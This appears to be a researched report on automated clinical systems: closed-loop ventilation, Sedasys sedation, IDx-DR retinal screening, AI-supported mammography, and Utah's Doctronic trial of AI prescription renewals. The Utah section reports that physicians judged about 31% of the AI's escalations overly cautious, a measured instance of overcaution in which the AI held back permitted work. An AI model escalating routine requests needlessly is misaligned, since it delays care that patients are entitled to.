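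Safety results also favoured the loop. Blood oxygen fell to a severely low level in 16.0% of patients with the loop and 21.1% of the others. Rescue treatments, mainly turning the patient face down, were needed by 14.4% of patients with the loop and 20.3% of the others. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, chance could explain both differences. The trial is good evidence that automated ventilation is about as safe as expert manual control, but only weak evidence that it is safer.

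### Earlier trials of automated weaning

Weaning is the gradual withdrawal of a ventilator's support until the patient breathes alone. In *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about automating it. Their review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, covered 62 trials with 5,052 patients and 11 automated systems.

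Cochrane's *Can automated systems reduce the time people spend on breathing machines* found that automation shortened ventilation by 24% (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%), or about 1.7 days for adults. Stays in intensive care were 14% shorter, and fewer patients needed a breathing tube put back (risk ratio 0.73). Deaths changed little, if at all (risk ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07). None of the trials reported quality of life.

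ACTiVE's results came too late for the review and fit poorly with its main finding. The review's 24% reduction, applied to the conventional group's 2.6 days, would have saved survivors about 0.6 days, which is outside ACTiVE's confidence interval. Two of the review's authors also helped write the ACTiVE protocol, so the two results do not come from rival groups.

The earlier trials averaged only about 80 patients each, and their results for time on the ventilator varied widely. Many also compared automation with weaker care than ACTiVE did. According to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, most were small or took place in units with variable practices. Software that continuously checks whether a patient can breathe alone could save many hours in such a unit if doctors there check only once a day, but the staff in ACTiVE were already checking often.

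ACTiVE is therefore the better guide for a hospital that follows strict weaning rules. A hospital with too few trained staff might still see the benefits found in the earlier trials, but it would first have to consider whether a written protocol would work as well for less money.

### Why better settings may not shorten illness

Patients stay on a ventilator until the problem that put them on it improves, and the settings often have little influence on that. About half of the patients in ACTiVE needed ventilation because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and only about a third because of respiratory failure. Many in the first group would have stayed on the ventilator until their brain recovered, however well the machine managed their lungs.

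There was also limited room for improvement, because both groups started the trial with breaths of about 6.5 ml per kilogram of body weight, within the recommended 6 to 8 ml. Preventing an occasional unsuitable breath may do little good if the lungs can tolerate it.

The last step, removing the breathing tube, was not automated. Suppose the loop reduces its support overnight and a patient is ready to breathe alone at 2 a.m. If the doctor does not remove the tube until 9 a.m., the patient gains nothing from being ready seven hours earlier.

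Better control may still save staff work. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a trial in 24 patients with severe lung injury, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with the automated mode and 17 with conventional ventilation. This saving is useful if nurses spend the time on patients, but it would be a risk if a hospital used it to justify having fewer people close enough to respond when a tube comes loose.

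### Sedasys and its pivotal trial

Propofol is a fast-acting anaesthetic that can also stop a patient's breathing. Its US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Patients having an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the bowel or stomach, traditionally received either propofol from an anaesthesia professional or an older combination of a sedative and an opioid from a nurse. Sedasys, from the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon Endo-Surgery, would let the endoscopy team give propofol themselves.

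FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the device worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the device gave a starting dose over three minutes before continuing at that rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It tested alertness by playing a sound and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze. If oxygen fell to 92%, the device paused the drug and later restarted it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, the device stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

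Sedasys could reduce the dose by itself but never raise it, so it was a closed loop in one direction only. In the trial, clinicians gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies with the device, and they could do so even while an alarm was sounding.

In 2007 the trial randomised 1,000 patients at eight centres to Sedasys or the older drugs. Its main outcome combined how far blood oxygen fell with how long it stayed low. For colonoscopy the average score was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with the older drugs. For stomach examinations the scores were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

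| Result | Sedasys | Older drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy patients with a drop in oxygen | 5% | 15% |
| Recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, colonoscopy (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Patients' satisfaction, colonoscopy (out of 100) | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended, both procedures | 2.4% | 1.0% |

These results cannot show how much of the benefit came from automation, because the two groups also received different drugs. Propofol might have produced the faster recovery without any software. Both groups started with at least the same low flow of extra oxygen, but Sedasys quadrupled that flow when a patient's oxygen level began to fall. This could account for some of its advantage on the main outcome. A third group, given propofol by an anaesthetist, would have helped separate these effects.

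The excess of deep sedation was 12 patients compared with 5, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Nobody in the Sedasys group had a serious adverse event, but with 496 patients the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 165, which is too high to be reassuring for a routine examination of healthy people.

### Refusal, approval and withdrawal

In May 2009 an expert panel voted 8 to 2 that the FDA should approve Sedasys with conditions, but the agency refused in 2010. Anaesthetists' groups had raised safety concerns, according to Medtech Insight's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. Ethicon protested that it had designed the trial with the FDA, as BioSpace's *Ethicon, Inc. Endo-Surgery Pleads With FDA Over Device Denial* reports. The company appealed, and the FDA agreed to reconsider, which it had done only once before, more than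 20 years earlier, according to Becker's ASC's *FDA Reconsiders Approval of Personalized Sedation System*.

The FDA had concluded that the cases of deep sedation did not justify letting more kinds of staff give propofol. It also objected that nobody had tested whether the company's proposed training prepared those staff to rescue a patient who stopped breathing. In May 2013 it approved the device for light to moderate sedation of healthy or mildly ill adults. The person managing the sedation needed special training and could not take part in the procedure, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site for emergencies.

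The company could have had that last restriction lifted through two further studies. One was to enrol 866 patients and test whether staff responded to alarms, and a single confirmed failure to respond could keep the restriction in place. The other was to enrol 7,430 patients and show that anaesthetists had to rescue fewer than one in a thousand. The FDA lists both studies as terminated. The alarm study stopped with 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

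Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, less than a year into a limited launch, and gave little explanation, as Gapinski (2016) reported for AORN, the US association of operating-room nurses. Others have since suggested several reasons for the withdrawal.

Cost is a plausible explanation, although this is an inference from the conditions of sale. Sedasys was mainly meant to save the expense of an anaesthetist, which was growing. *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* reports that anaesthesia services took part in 16.7% of US outpatient colonoscopies in 2006 and 58.1% in 2015, with little effect on the quality of the procedure. But a clinic with Sedasys still needed an anaesthesia professional in the building. A large hospital could share one among several rooms, while a small clinic would have saved much less.

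Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, put more weight on the device's limits. It could not deepen sedation by itself, its dosing was too slow for short examinations, and it was approved for no more than moderate sedation, which left both patients and doctors dissatisfied. Examinations in the company's early studies averaged about seven minutes, but the starting dose took three minutes and staff had to wait another three between rate increases.

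Doctors in the trial much preferred Sedasys to the older drugs, which seems to contradict that account. However, the trial did not compare Sedasys with anaesthesia staff, who could use propofol to sedate patients faster and more deeply. By the time Sedasys went on sale, these staff were already involved in more than half of outpatient colonoscopies.

Professional opposition probably contributed to the delay, though it did not prevent the approval. Anaesthetists stood to lose work to the device, but self-interest does not fully explain their opposition, because their concern about deep sedation had some support in the trial.

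The conditions of approval and the limited benefit best explain the failure of Sedasys. Clinics that used it still had to have an anaesthesia professional on site, and their patients recovered only about four minutes faster and were hardly more satisfied. Few clinics had reason to buy it under those conditions, and without more clinics the company had little chance of enrolling the thousands of patients it needed to get the conditions changed. The withdrawal is not evidence that Sedasys was unsafe.

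### Agreement by or for an unconscious patient

Patients have time to discuss sedation before a planned colonoscopy. If the trial's results held, about 100 fewer patients in every 1,000 would have a drop in oxygen with Sedasys, and perhaps 14 more would be sedated more deeply than intended. Some patients would accept that trade-off, while others might prefer an anaesthetist because they fear feeling the procedure more than they fear deep sedation.

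Patients agree to a way of choosing doses rather than to each dose, as they do with an anaesthetist. Automation changes who is responsible for noticing trouble once the patient no longer can. A useful agreement would therefore cover how deep the sedation may go, what makes the device stop, and who will be watching. The handset can't replace this agreement, because a squeeze shows only that the patient is awake enough to respond, not that they want to continue.

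Most patients in ACTiVE could not consent in advance. Fewer than 2% entered intensive care after planned surgery, and the rest had little or no warning. Botta and colleagues used deferred consent, in which the trial treatment begins before anyone agrees to it. A legal representative, often a relative, then had 72 hours to give written consent, and staff also asked patients for consent after they recovered.

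The researchers did not obtain this consent for 313 of the 1,514 people randomised, so they excluded them from the analysis. The proportion excluded was similar in the two groups, so the comparison was probably still fair, although the excluded patients may have included some without relatives nearby.

Deferred consent gives a representative less control than it appears to. Survivors spent about three days on the ventilator, so a refusal near the 72-hour limit could come when treatment was almost over. It would keep the patient's data out of the trial but could not undo the ventilation. More than a third of the patients had died by day 28, and many of them must have died without the chance to decide for themselves.

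Outside research, staff normally choose the ventilator mode without asking the family. A representative can usually contribute more by telling staff what the patient would have wanted from intensive care. If a patient had said that she never wanted to spend months on a ventilator, her instruction applies whether a nurse or software adjusts the settings. Software that keeps her stable will not prompt staff to consider her wishes, so they have to ask about them.

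## Screening images read without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes this disease, diabetic retinopathy, as the leading cause of blindness in US adults of working age. Early treatment can often stop it from getting worse, but patients usually notice nothing at first, so they need regular eye examinations. Many do not have them.

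In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. It was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also reading the image, according to the trade magazine CLP. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

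### From photograph to referral

The examination takes about ten minutes in an ordinary diabetes or primary care clinic. Wolf and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A member of staff photographs the retina, with one image centred on the area of sharpest vision and another on the optic nerve.
2. The software checks the quality of each image and prompts the operator to retake a poor one. After three failed attempts it reports that the images are inadequate, and the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist.
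3. If the images are good enough, the software gives a result within a minute.
4. Staff tell the patient the result and, if it is positive, explain how to see a specialist.

According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), if the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should return in 12 months. "More than mild" means at least level 35 on a standard severity scale, or swelling in the central retina.

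The software does not choose a treatment. Patients with a positive result see a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Most of the risk of full automation comes from negative results, because those patients go home for a year and no clinician looks at their photographs. Patients with unreadable images are sent to a specialist, which is a form of escalation.

### Accuracy in the pivotal trial

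Two measures describe the accuracy of a screening test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A test that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so neither measure means much without the other.

The FDA based its decision on a trial of 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* compared the software's results with those of expert graders, who had wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both exceeded the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance, although the true sensitivity could plausibly be below 85%. The software missed about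 25 of the 198 participants with the disease.

It obtained readable images from 96.1% of participants. Routine clinics may do worse because, according to Wolf and colleagues, adults' images are more often unreadable when staff do not first widen the pupils with eye drops.

Other systems have also read photographs accurately. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt detected 95.7% of the disease that needed referral in 30,405 screening episodes from England's national programme. This result can't be compared directly with IDx-DR's because the two studies had different patients and reference standards. The newest validation study, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), tested a third system in more than 1,200 patients, and some of its authors work for the manufacturer. An accurate reading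 can protect a patient's sight only if the patient then sees a specialist.

### The ACCESS trial

Wolf and colleagues tested whether IDx-DR gets more people examined. Their ACCESS trial randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a Johns Hopkins diabetes centre in Baltimore. In one group, 81 patients had the AI examination during their clinic visit. In the other, staff explained why eye examinations are important and gave patients a handout on how to arrange one with an eye specialist.

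Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group and 18 of 82 in the comparison group (22%) had completed an examination. Much of that difference probably came from having the camera in a clinic the AI group was already visiting. Those patients only had to stay a little longer, while the others had to make another appointment. A clinic that took the same photographs and sent them to a distant specialist might have completed nearly as many examinations. ACCESS did not test that option, and Wolf and colleagues call for a trial that does.

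Automating the reading gives patients an immediate result without using specialist time. The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and staff told them before they left. Sixteen of the 25 (64%, 95% confidence interval 43% to 81%) saw a specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues report that after screening by remote specialists, only 5% to 30% of patients who need follow-up get it.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda that tested the effect of speed more directly by randomising 275 patients whom the software had flagged. Of those who received the AI result immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader's advice. The difference was barely statistically significant. The result suggests that a human reader who could answer within minutes might achieve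 much of the same benefit.

ACCESS found more false alarms than the pivotal trial. A retina specialist reviewed all the photographs and found no missed disease, but specificity was only 78.9%. Those figures imply that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease and 15 did not. With only ten cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 70%. The patients were under 22, an age group for which the FDA has not authorised the system, so these results are weak evidence of its accuracy in adults. One or more authors list Digital Diagnostics as an affiliation.

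Of the 35 trial participants who had never had an eye examination, 29 had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The AI examination reached such patients as easily as anyone else. However, the nine flagged patients who did not see a specialist were also more likely to have Medicaid or to be Black. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but these groups could still miss out on treatment even when they are examined.

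### What happens to 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 adults with diabetes visit a clinic and 100 of them (10%) have more than mild retinopathy, compared with 23.8% in the pivotal trial. Assume also that the software performs as it did in that trial, and that unreadable images are equally common in people with and without the disease.

- Thirty-nine patients have unreadable images, including four with the disease, and the clinic refers them all.
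- Of the 96 other patients with the disease, the software flags 84 and misses 12.
- Of the 865 other patients without it, the software wrongly flags 80.

The clinic therefore refers about 203 patients, 88 of whom have the disease. About half of the patients the software flags do not have it. If the disease were as common as in the pivotal trial, only a quarter of flagged patients would not have it, even with the same software accuracy.

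The table assumes that 64% of referred patients see a specialist, as in ACCESS. It compares this clinic with one that has no camera and asks all 1,000 patients to see a specialist. In 2018, an FDA official estimated that about half of patients with diabetes do not see their eye doctor every year, according to CLP. In the ACCESS comparison group, 78% did not see one. The table also generously assumes that specialists never miss the disease.

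| Out of 1,000 patients, 100 with the disease | AI in the clinic | No camera, 50% see a specialist | No camera, 22% see a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease who see a specialist | 56 | 50 | 22 |
| Patients with the disease who do not | 44 | 50 | 78 |
| Specialist visits | 130 | 500 | 220 |

The AI clinic finds more disease than the clinic without a camera if fewer than about 56% of patients would have seen a specialist anyway. If only 51.5% of referred patients see the specialist, as in Rwanda, that limit falls to about 45%. A clinic where half the patients already see a specialist would then find slightly more disease without the software, but it would use several times as many specialist appointments.

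Many clinics are well below either limit. According to a national figure cited by Wolf and colleagues, 15.3% of US adults with diabetes completed an eye examination in 2018. The FDA official's estimate implies a much higher rate, but both rates support automated screening if flagged patients are as likely to see a specialist as those in ACCESS.

Of the 44 patients with the disease who do not reach a specialist in the AI clinic, the software misses only 12. The other 32 are referred but do not go. Raising attendance among referred patients from 64% to 80% would bring 14 more patients with the disease to a specialist, while a perfect algorithm would bring only eight more. A clinic might therefore do more good by phoning referred patients than by buying better software.

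Screening a year later could catch the 12 missed patients, unless the software misses them again for the same reason. Until then, a negative result could lead some of them to skip a specialist visit they would otherwise have made.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out another drawback of autonomous systems, which gain speed and access but lose continual feedback from clinicians. A clinic could restore some of that feedback by sending a random sample of negative images to a specialist. In the example, about one negative result in 65 is wrong, so the clinic would need a sample of several hundred to notice a doubling of the error rate.

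### Breast screening with AI support

Breast screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), so the alternative to AI there is a reading by two experts. Patients screened with IDx-DR would often have had no examination otherwise.

Even two experts miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Between 20% and 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Interval cancers are often more advanced than those found at screening, so their number is an important test of any new way of reading mammograms.

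MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, provides the strongest evidence so far. It compared standard double reading with an approach in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the higher-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, recalls for further tests and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reported the final results in January 2026.

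| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only about seven more false alarms, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less frequent in the AI-supported group (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but chance could easily explain the difference, so ecancer overstates the result by calling it a 12% reduction. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

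The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance aside, the other 65 or so were probably cancers that the next round of screening would have found, or cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Treating the second kind harms women without benefiting them. Some of the extra cancers had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules (68 compared with 45). About half of that increase was high-grade disease, which is more likely to become dangerous, so the extra detection probably did not lead mostly to overtreatment.

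MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The benefit may not carry over to the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, a 2026 Johns Hopkins study found no significant change in cancer detection or recalls when one radiologist read with AI.

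The NHS in the UK is now testing a similar change on a much larger scale. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women will take part in the EDITH trial, which will examine whether most mammograms need only one specialist with AI instead of two specialists. Women can opt out, and a specialist will still see every scan.

### Mammograms that AI clears alone

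The Spanish AITIC study removed radiologists from most readings. AI classed low-risk mammograms as normal with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the study's results from March 2026, which cover 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024.

With this approach, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. The number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found. Both increases came from ordinary mammography. In tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, both rates stayed about the same.

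In AITIC, two radiologists also read every examination in the standard way, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by the software's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical. The women therefore did not depend on the AI, and the comparison was fair because both methods assessed the same women. If the radiologists found a cancer on a mammogram that the AI had cleared, the researchers could count it as a miss by the AI.

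But the study can't show what would happen if no radiologist read the mammograms that AI cleared. Radiologists who saw only higher-risk mammograms might read them more or less accurately. Allegretto gives no rate of interval cancers. At the rate in MASAI's standard group, 31,301 women would have about 55 interval cancers in two years, too few to detect a modest increase. AITIC is good evidence that AI clearance can work alongside normal screening, but it does not yet show that AI clearance can safely replace it.

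The useful measure of an AI that clears mammograms without a doctor is the share of all cancers that it misses. A high percentage of correct clearances is not enough, because fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, so a programme that cleared mammograms at random would be right more than 99% of the time.

The share of cancers missed depends on how many mammograms a programme lets the AI clear. In an earlier simulation on past mammograms, clearing the 60% with the lowest AI scores missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found, according to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*. Clearing 70% missed 0.3% of them, and clearing 80% missed 2.6%.

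*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a Norwegian study of past tomosynthesis images. Using AI to choose which images radiologists read could cut readings by about 70%, but it would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In a programme that screened 10,000 women and found 60 cancers, there would be about 14,000 fewer readings and one or two missed cancers. Radiologists might save more women by using that time elsewhere, but these would not be the women whose cancers were missed.

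Those two studies used different software and images, and their results differ about ninefold at a similar reduction in work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of studies published from 2015 to 2025, also found that AI accuracy varied widely between programmes. It concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. The meta-analysis predates MASAI's interval cancer results, but they do not change its conclusion because radiologists read every mammogram in MASAI.

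A system that works well in one programme can need adjustment in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the NHS. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. When they ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted, so they had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. Before anyone noticed such a shift, a programme that relied on the AI to clear mammograms might have sent home women whose mammograms needed a human reader.

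Some groups of women may also need different rules. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women who had previously had breast surgery or had markers left after a biopsy. Among 18 interval cancers, the AI had rated the mammogram low risk in 8 and marked the correct spot in only 3. Radiologists had missed these cancers too, so AI clearance would not have made the outcome worse, but a second reading by this AI would have offered such women little protection.

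### Why the same accuracy leads to different answers

In MASAI's standard group, about 67 in every 10,000 women had a cancer that doctors found at screening or in the following two years. The two radiologists found about 50 of these cancers and recalled about 150 women without cancer. If software read mammograms with the sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%) that IDx-DR had for eye disease, it would find 58 of the cancers and recall about 920 women without cancer.

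Replacing both radiologists with this software would therefore find eight or nine more cancers but cause about 775 more false alarms. Few programmes would accept that. In a region with no screening, however, the software would find 58 cancers. Using it there could be worthwhile if local hospitals had enough staff to investigate nearly 1,000 recalls.

Real AI systems have a similar weakness when they decide without a radiologist whom to recall. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a US study in which radiologists recalled 7.2% of women after ordinary mammography. The AI would have recalled 14% at its stricter threshold and 41.8% at its looser one. The researchers still thought radiologists could probably trust its low-risk results. This supports letting AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms while radiologists decide whom to recall, as in AITIC.

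The consequences of an error also differ between retinopathy and breast screening. A false alarm for retinopathy usually leads to one more eye examination, while a woman recalled after a mammogram may need more scans and a biopsy. If the software misses retinopathy, the patient should have another photograph in 12 months. The NHS invites women for breast screening only every three years, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, so a missed cancer may have much longer to grow.

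In the break-even model, the case for automation is strongest where no clinician would otherwise act, and diabetic patients who go unexamined are close to that situation. The case could also strengthen in breast screening if radiologists become scarcer. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists told LBC that more than a fifth of the UK's breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030. For some women, the fair comparison may then be between AI clearance now and two expert readers after a long delay.

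### Who is liable for a missed case

The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the device's results in place of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It makes sense for a device that works without clinician review, because a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't check the result. However, the contract mainly determines whether the company or the clinic pays, while whom a patient can sue depends on the law where they live.

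The manufacturer is most clearly responsible when the software misses disease that is visible in a good photograph. Its responsibility for other failures is less clear. Staff might never tell a patient about a positive result, or a doctor might ignore a patient's new loss of vision because the last result was negative. A clinic might also use the system on a 15-year-old, which the FDA has not authorised, and the contract might not cover that use.

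These gaps affect more patients than the software's errors do. In the example of 1,000 patients, 32 people with the disease were referred but did not see a specialist, while the software missed 12. The manufacturer's promise may not help those 32 people.

Liability also gives the manufacturer a reason to flag more patients if it pays for missed disease but not for unnecessary specialist visits. Regulators can limit this by requiring a minimum specificity, as the pivotal trial did.

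Responsibility for mammograms that AI clears alone is still unsettled. The EDITH trial avoids the problem because NHS staff still make all clinical decisions. Allegretto reports that the AITIC researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions of leaving out the radiologist. The manufacturer ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that the FDA has not cleared its software for this use. A US hospital that used it this way anyway might find it hard to shift the blame to the company. Before starting, any programme would need to decide who compensates a woman whose cancer was visible on a mammogram that no radiologist read.

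## Utah's trials of prescriptions issued by AI

Utah has let companies test software that issues prescriptions, a task that state law normally reserves for licensed professionals. This goes further than IDx-DR, which can refer a patient to a specialist but can't treat anyone. The first company, Doctronic, runs an online health service that combines an AI chatbot with video visits to doctors. In its Utah trial, the AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began offering first-time prescriptions for acne.

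A prescription covers a limited supply, so people who take a drug for years need regular renewals. The decision to renew is usually routine, and a delay can leave the patient without medicine. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists cost and a shortage of doctors as obstacles to renewal. But a renewal is also a chance to notice that a drug no longer suits the patient, and critics of the trial fear that AI will miss this.

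### How the state set its rules aside

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with a company to suspend particular state rules for a limited trial, if the agency that enforces those rules also signs. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

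Utah's licensing agency promised that for 12 months it would not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals, as long as the company kept to the agreement. The state did not change its law or license the AI, and other state and federal laws still applied. Either the AI office or the company could end the trial at any time.

### From request to pharmacy

The agreement describes how a request moves through the system:

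1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity. The company tells them that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have supplied. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a Utah physician.
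4. It asks what the drug is for, how well it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. Otherwise it escalates the case.
6. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from AI, and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

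Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at the start, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

The AI may renew prescriptions only for drugs on an approved list of about 190. The list excludes controlled substances (drugs legally restricted because people may abuse them), injections and short courses of antibiotics. Most are common treatments such as blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. A few carry more risk, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

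### How physicians' review shrinks

The agreement reduces clinician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ on some of these details. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only a 10% sample in phase 2.

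In phase 1, a physician must approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, so the AI only makes a recommendation. Full automation starts in phase 2. Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare, although Becker's reported in January that AI was renewing prescriptions without physician involvement. The results so far therefore come from AI whose prescriptions needed a physician's approval.

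The state has since made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pharmacies must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance, and the office must also approve the move. Previously, 250 prescriptions in total were enough. The change is a substantial improvement, because 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug. The original list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase 2.

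Even so, 250 prescriptions are too few to rule out uncommon errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Errors would take longer to detect in phase 3. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made a serious mistake in five, a 10% sample would contain one of those mistakes about every two months, and a 5% sample about every four.

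### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the request, and in 97% of cases at least one of them approved the renewal. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

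Applied to 100 requests, those percentages give the following numbers.

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician did not agree, but the second did | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

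If the AI had acted alone, all 72 renewals it recommended would have gone to the pharmacy, including about two that neither physician approved and another four that the first physician would have held back.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because second physicians reviewed only the first physicians' objections, not the 66 approvals, so their reviews could only increase the rate of agreement. The 91% figure does not have this bias. However, the second physicians rejected about two-thirds of the objections, so some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the AI.

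Both physicians judged each request from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed that a patient's kidneys were failing, the physicians could agree with it and make the same mistake.

The sample was also small. If it contained 200 requests, the AI would have recommended 144 renewals, and physicians would have approved all but about four. The true share of renewals that neither physician would approve could then be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

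The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has a stake in the AI's success, and automation bias may also have made them more likely to agree with the AI. The AI office has started an independent review. Nobody sent the same requests to ordinary clinics for comparison, so the results don't show whether the AI is more or less careful than usual care.

The figures measure agreement between physicians and the AI, not whether patients took their medicines more regularly or came to harm. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did "not yet have robust evidence on benefits". It planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. It had heard anecdotally that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages.

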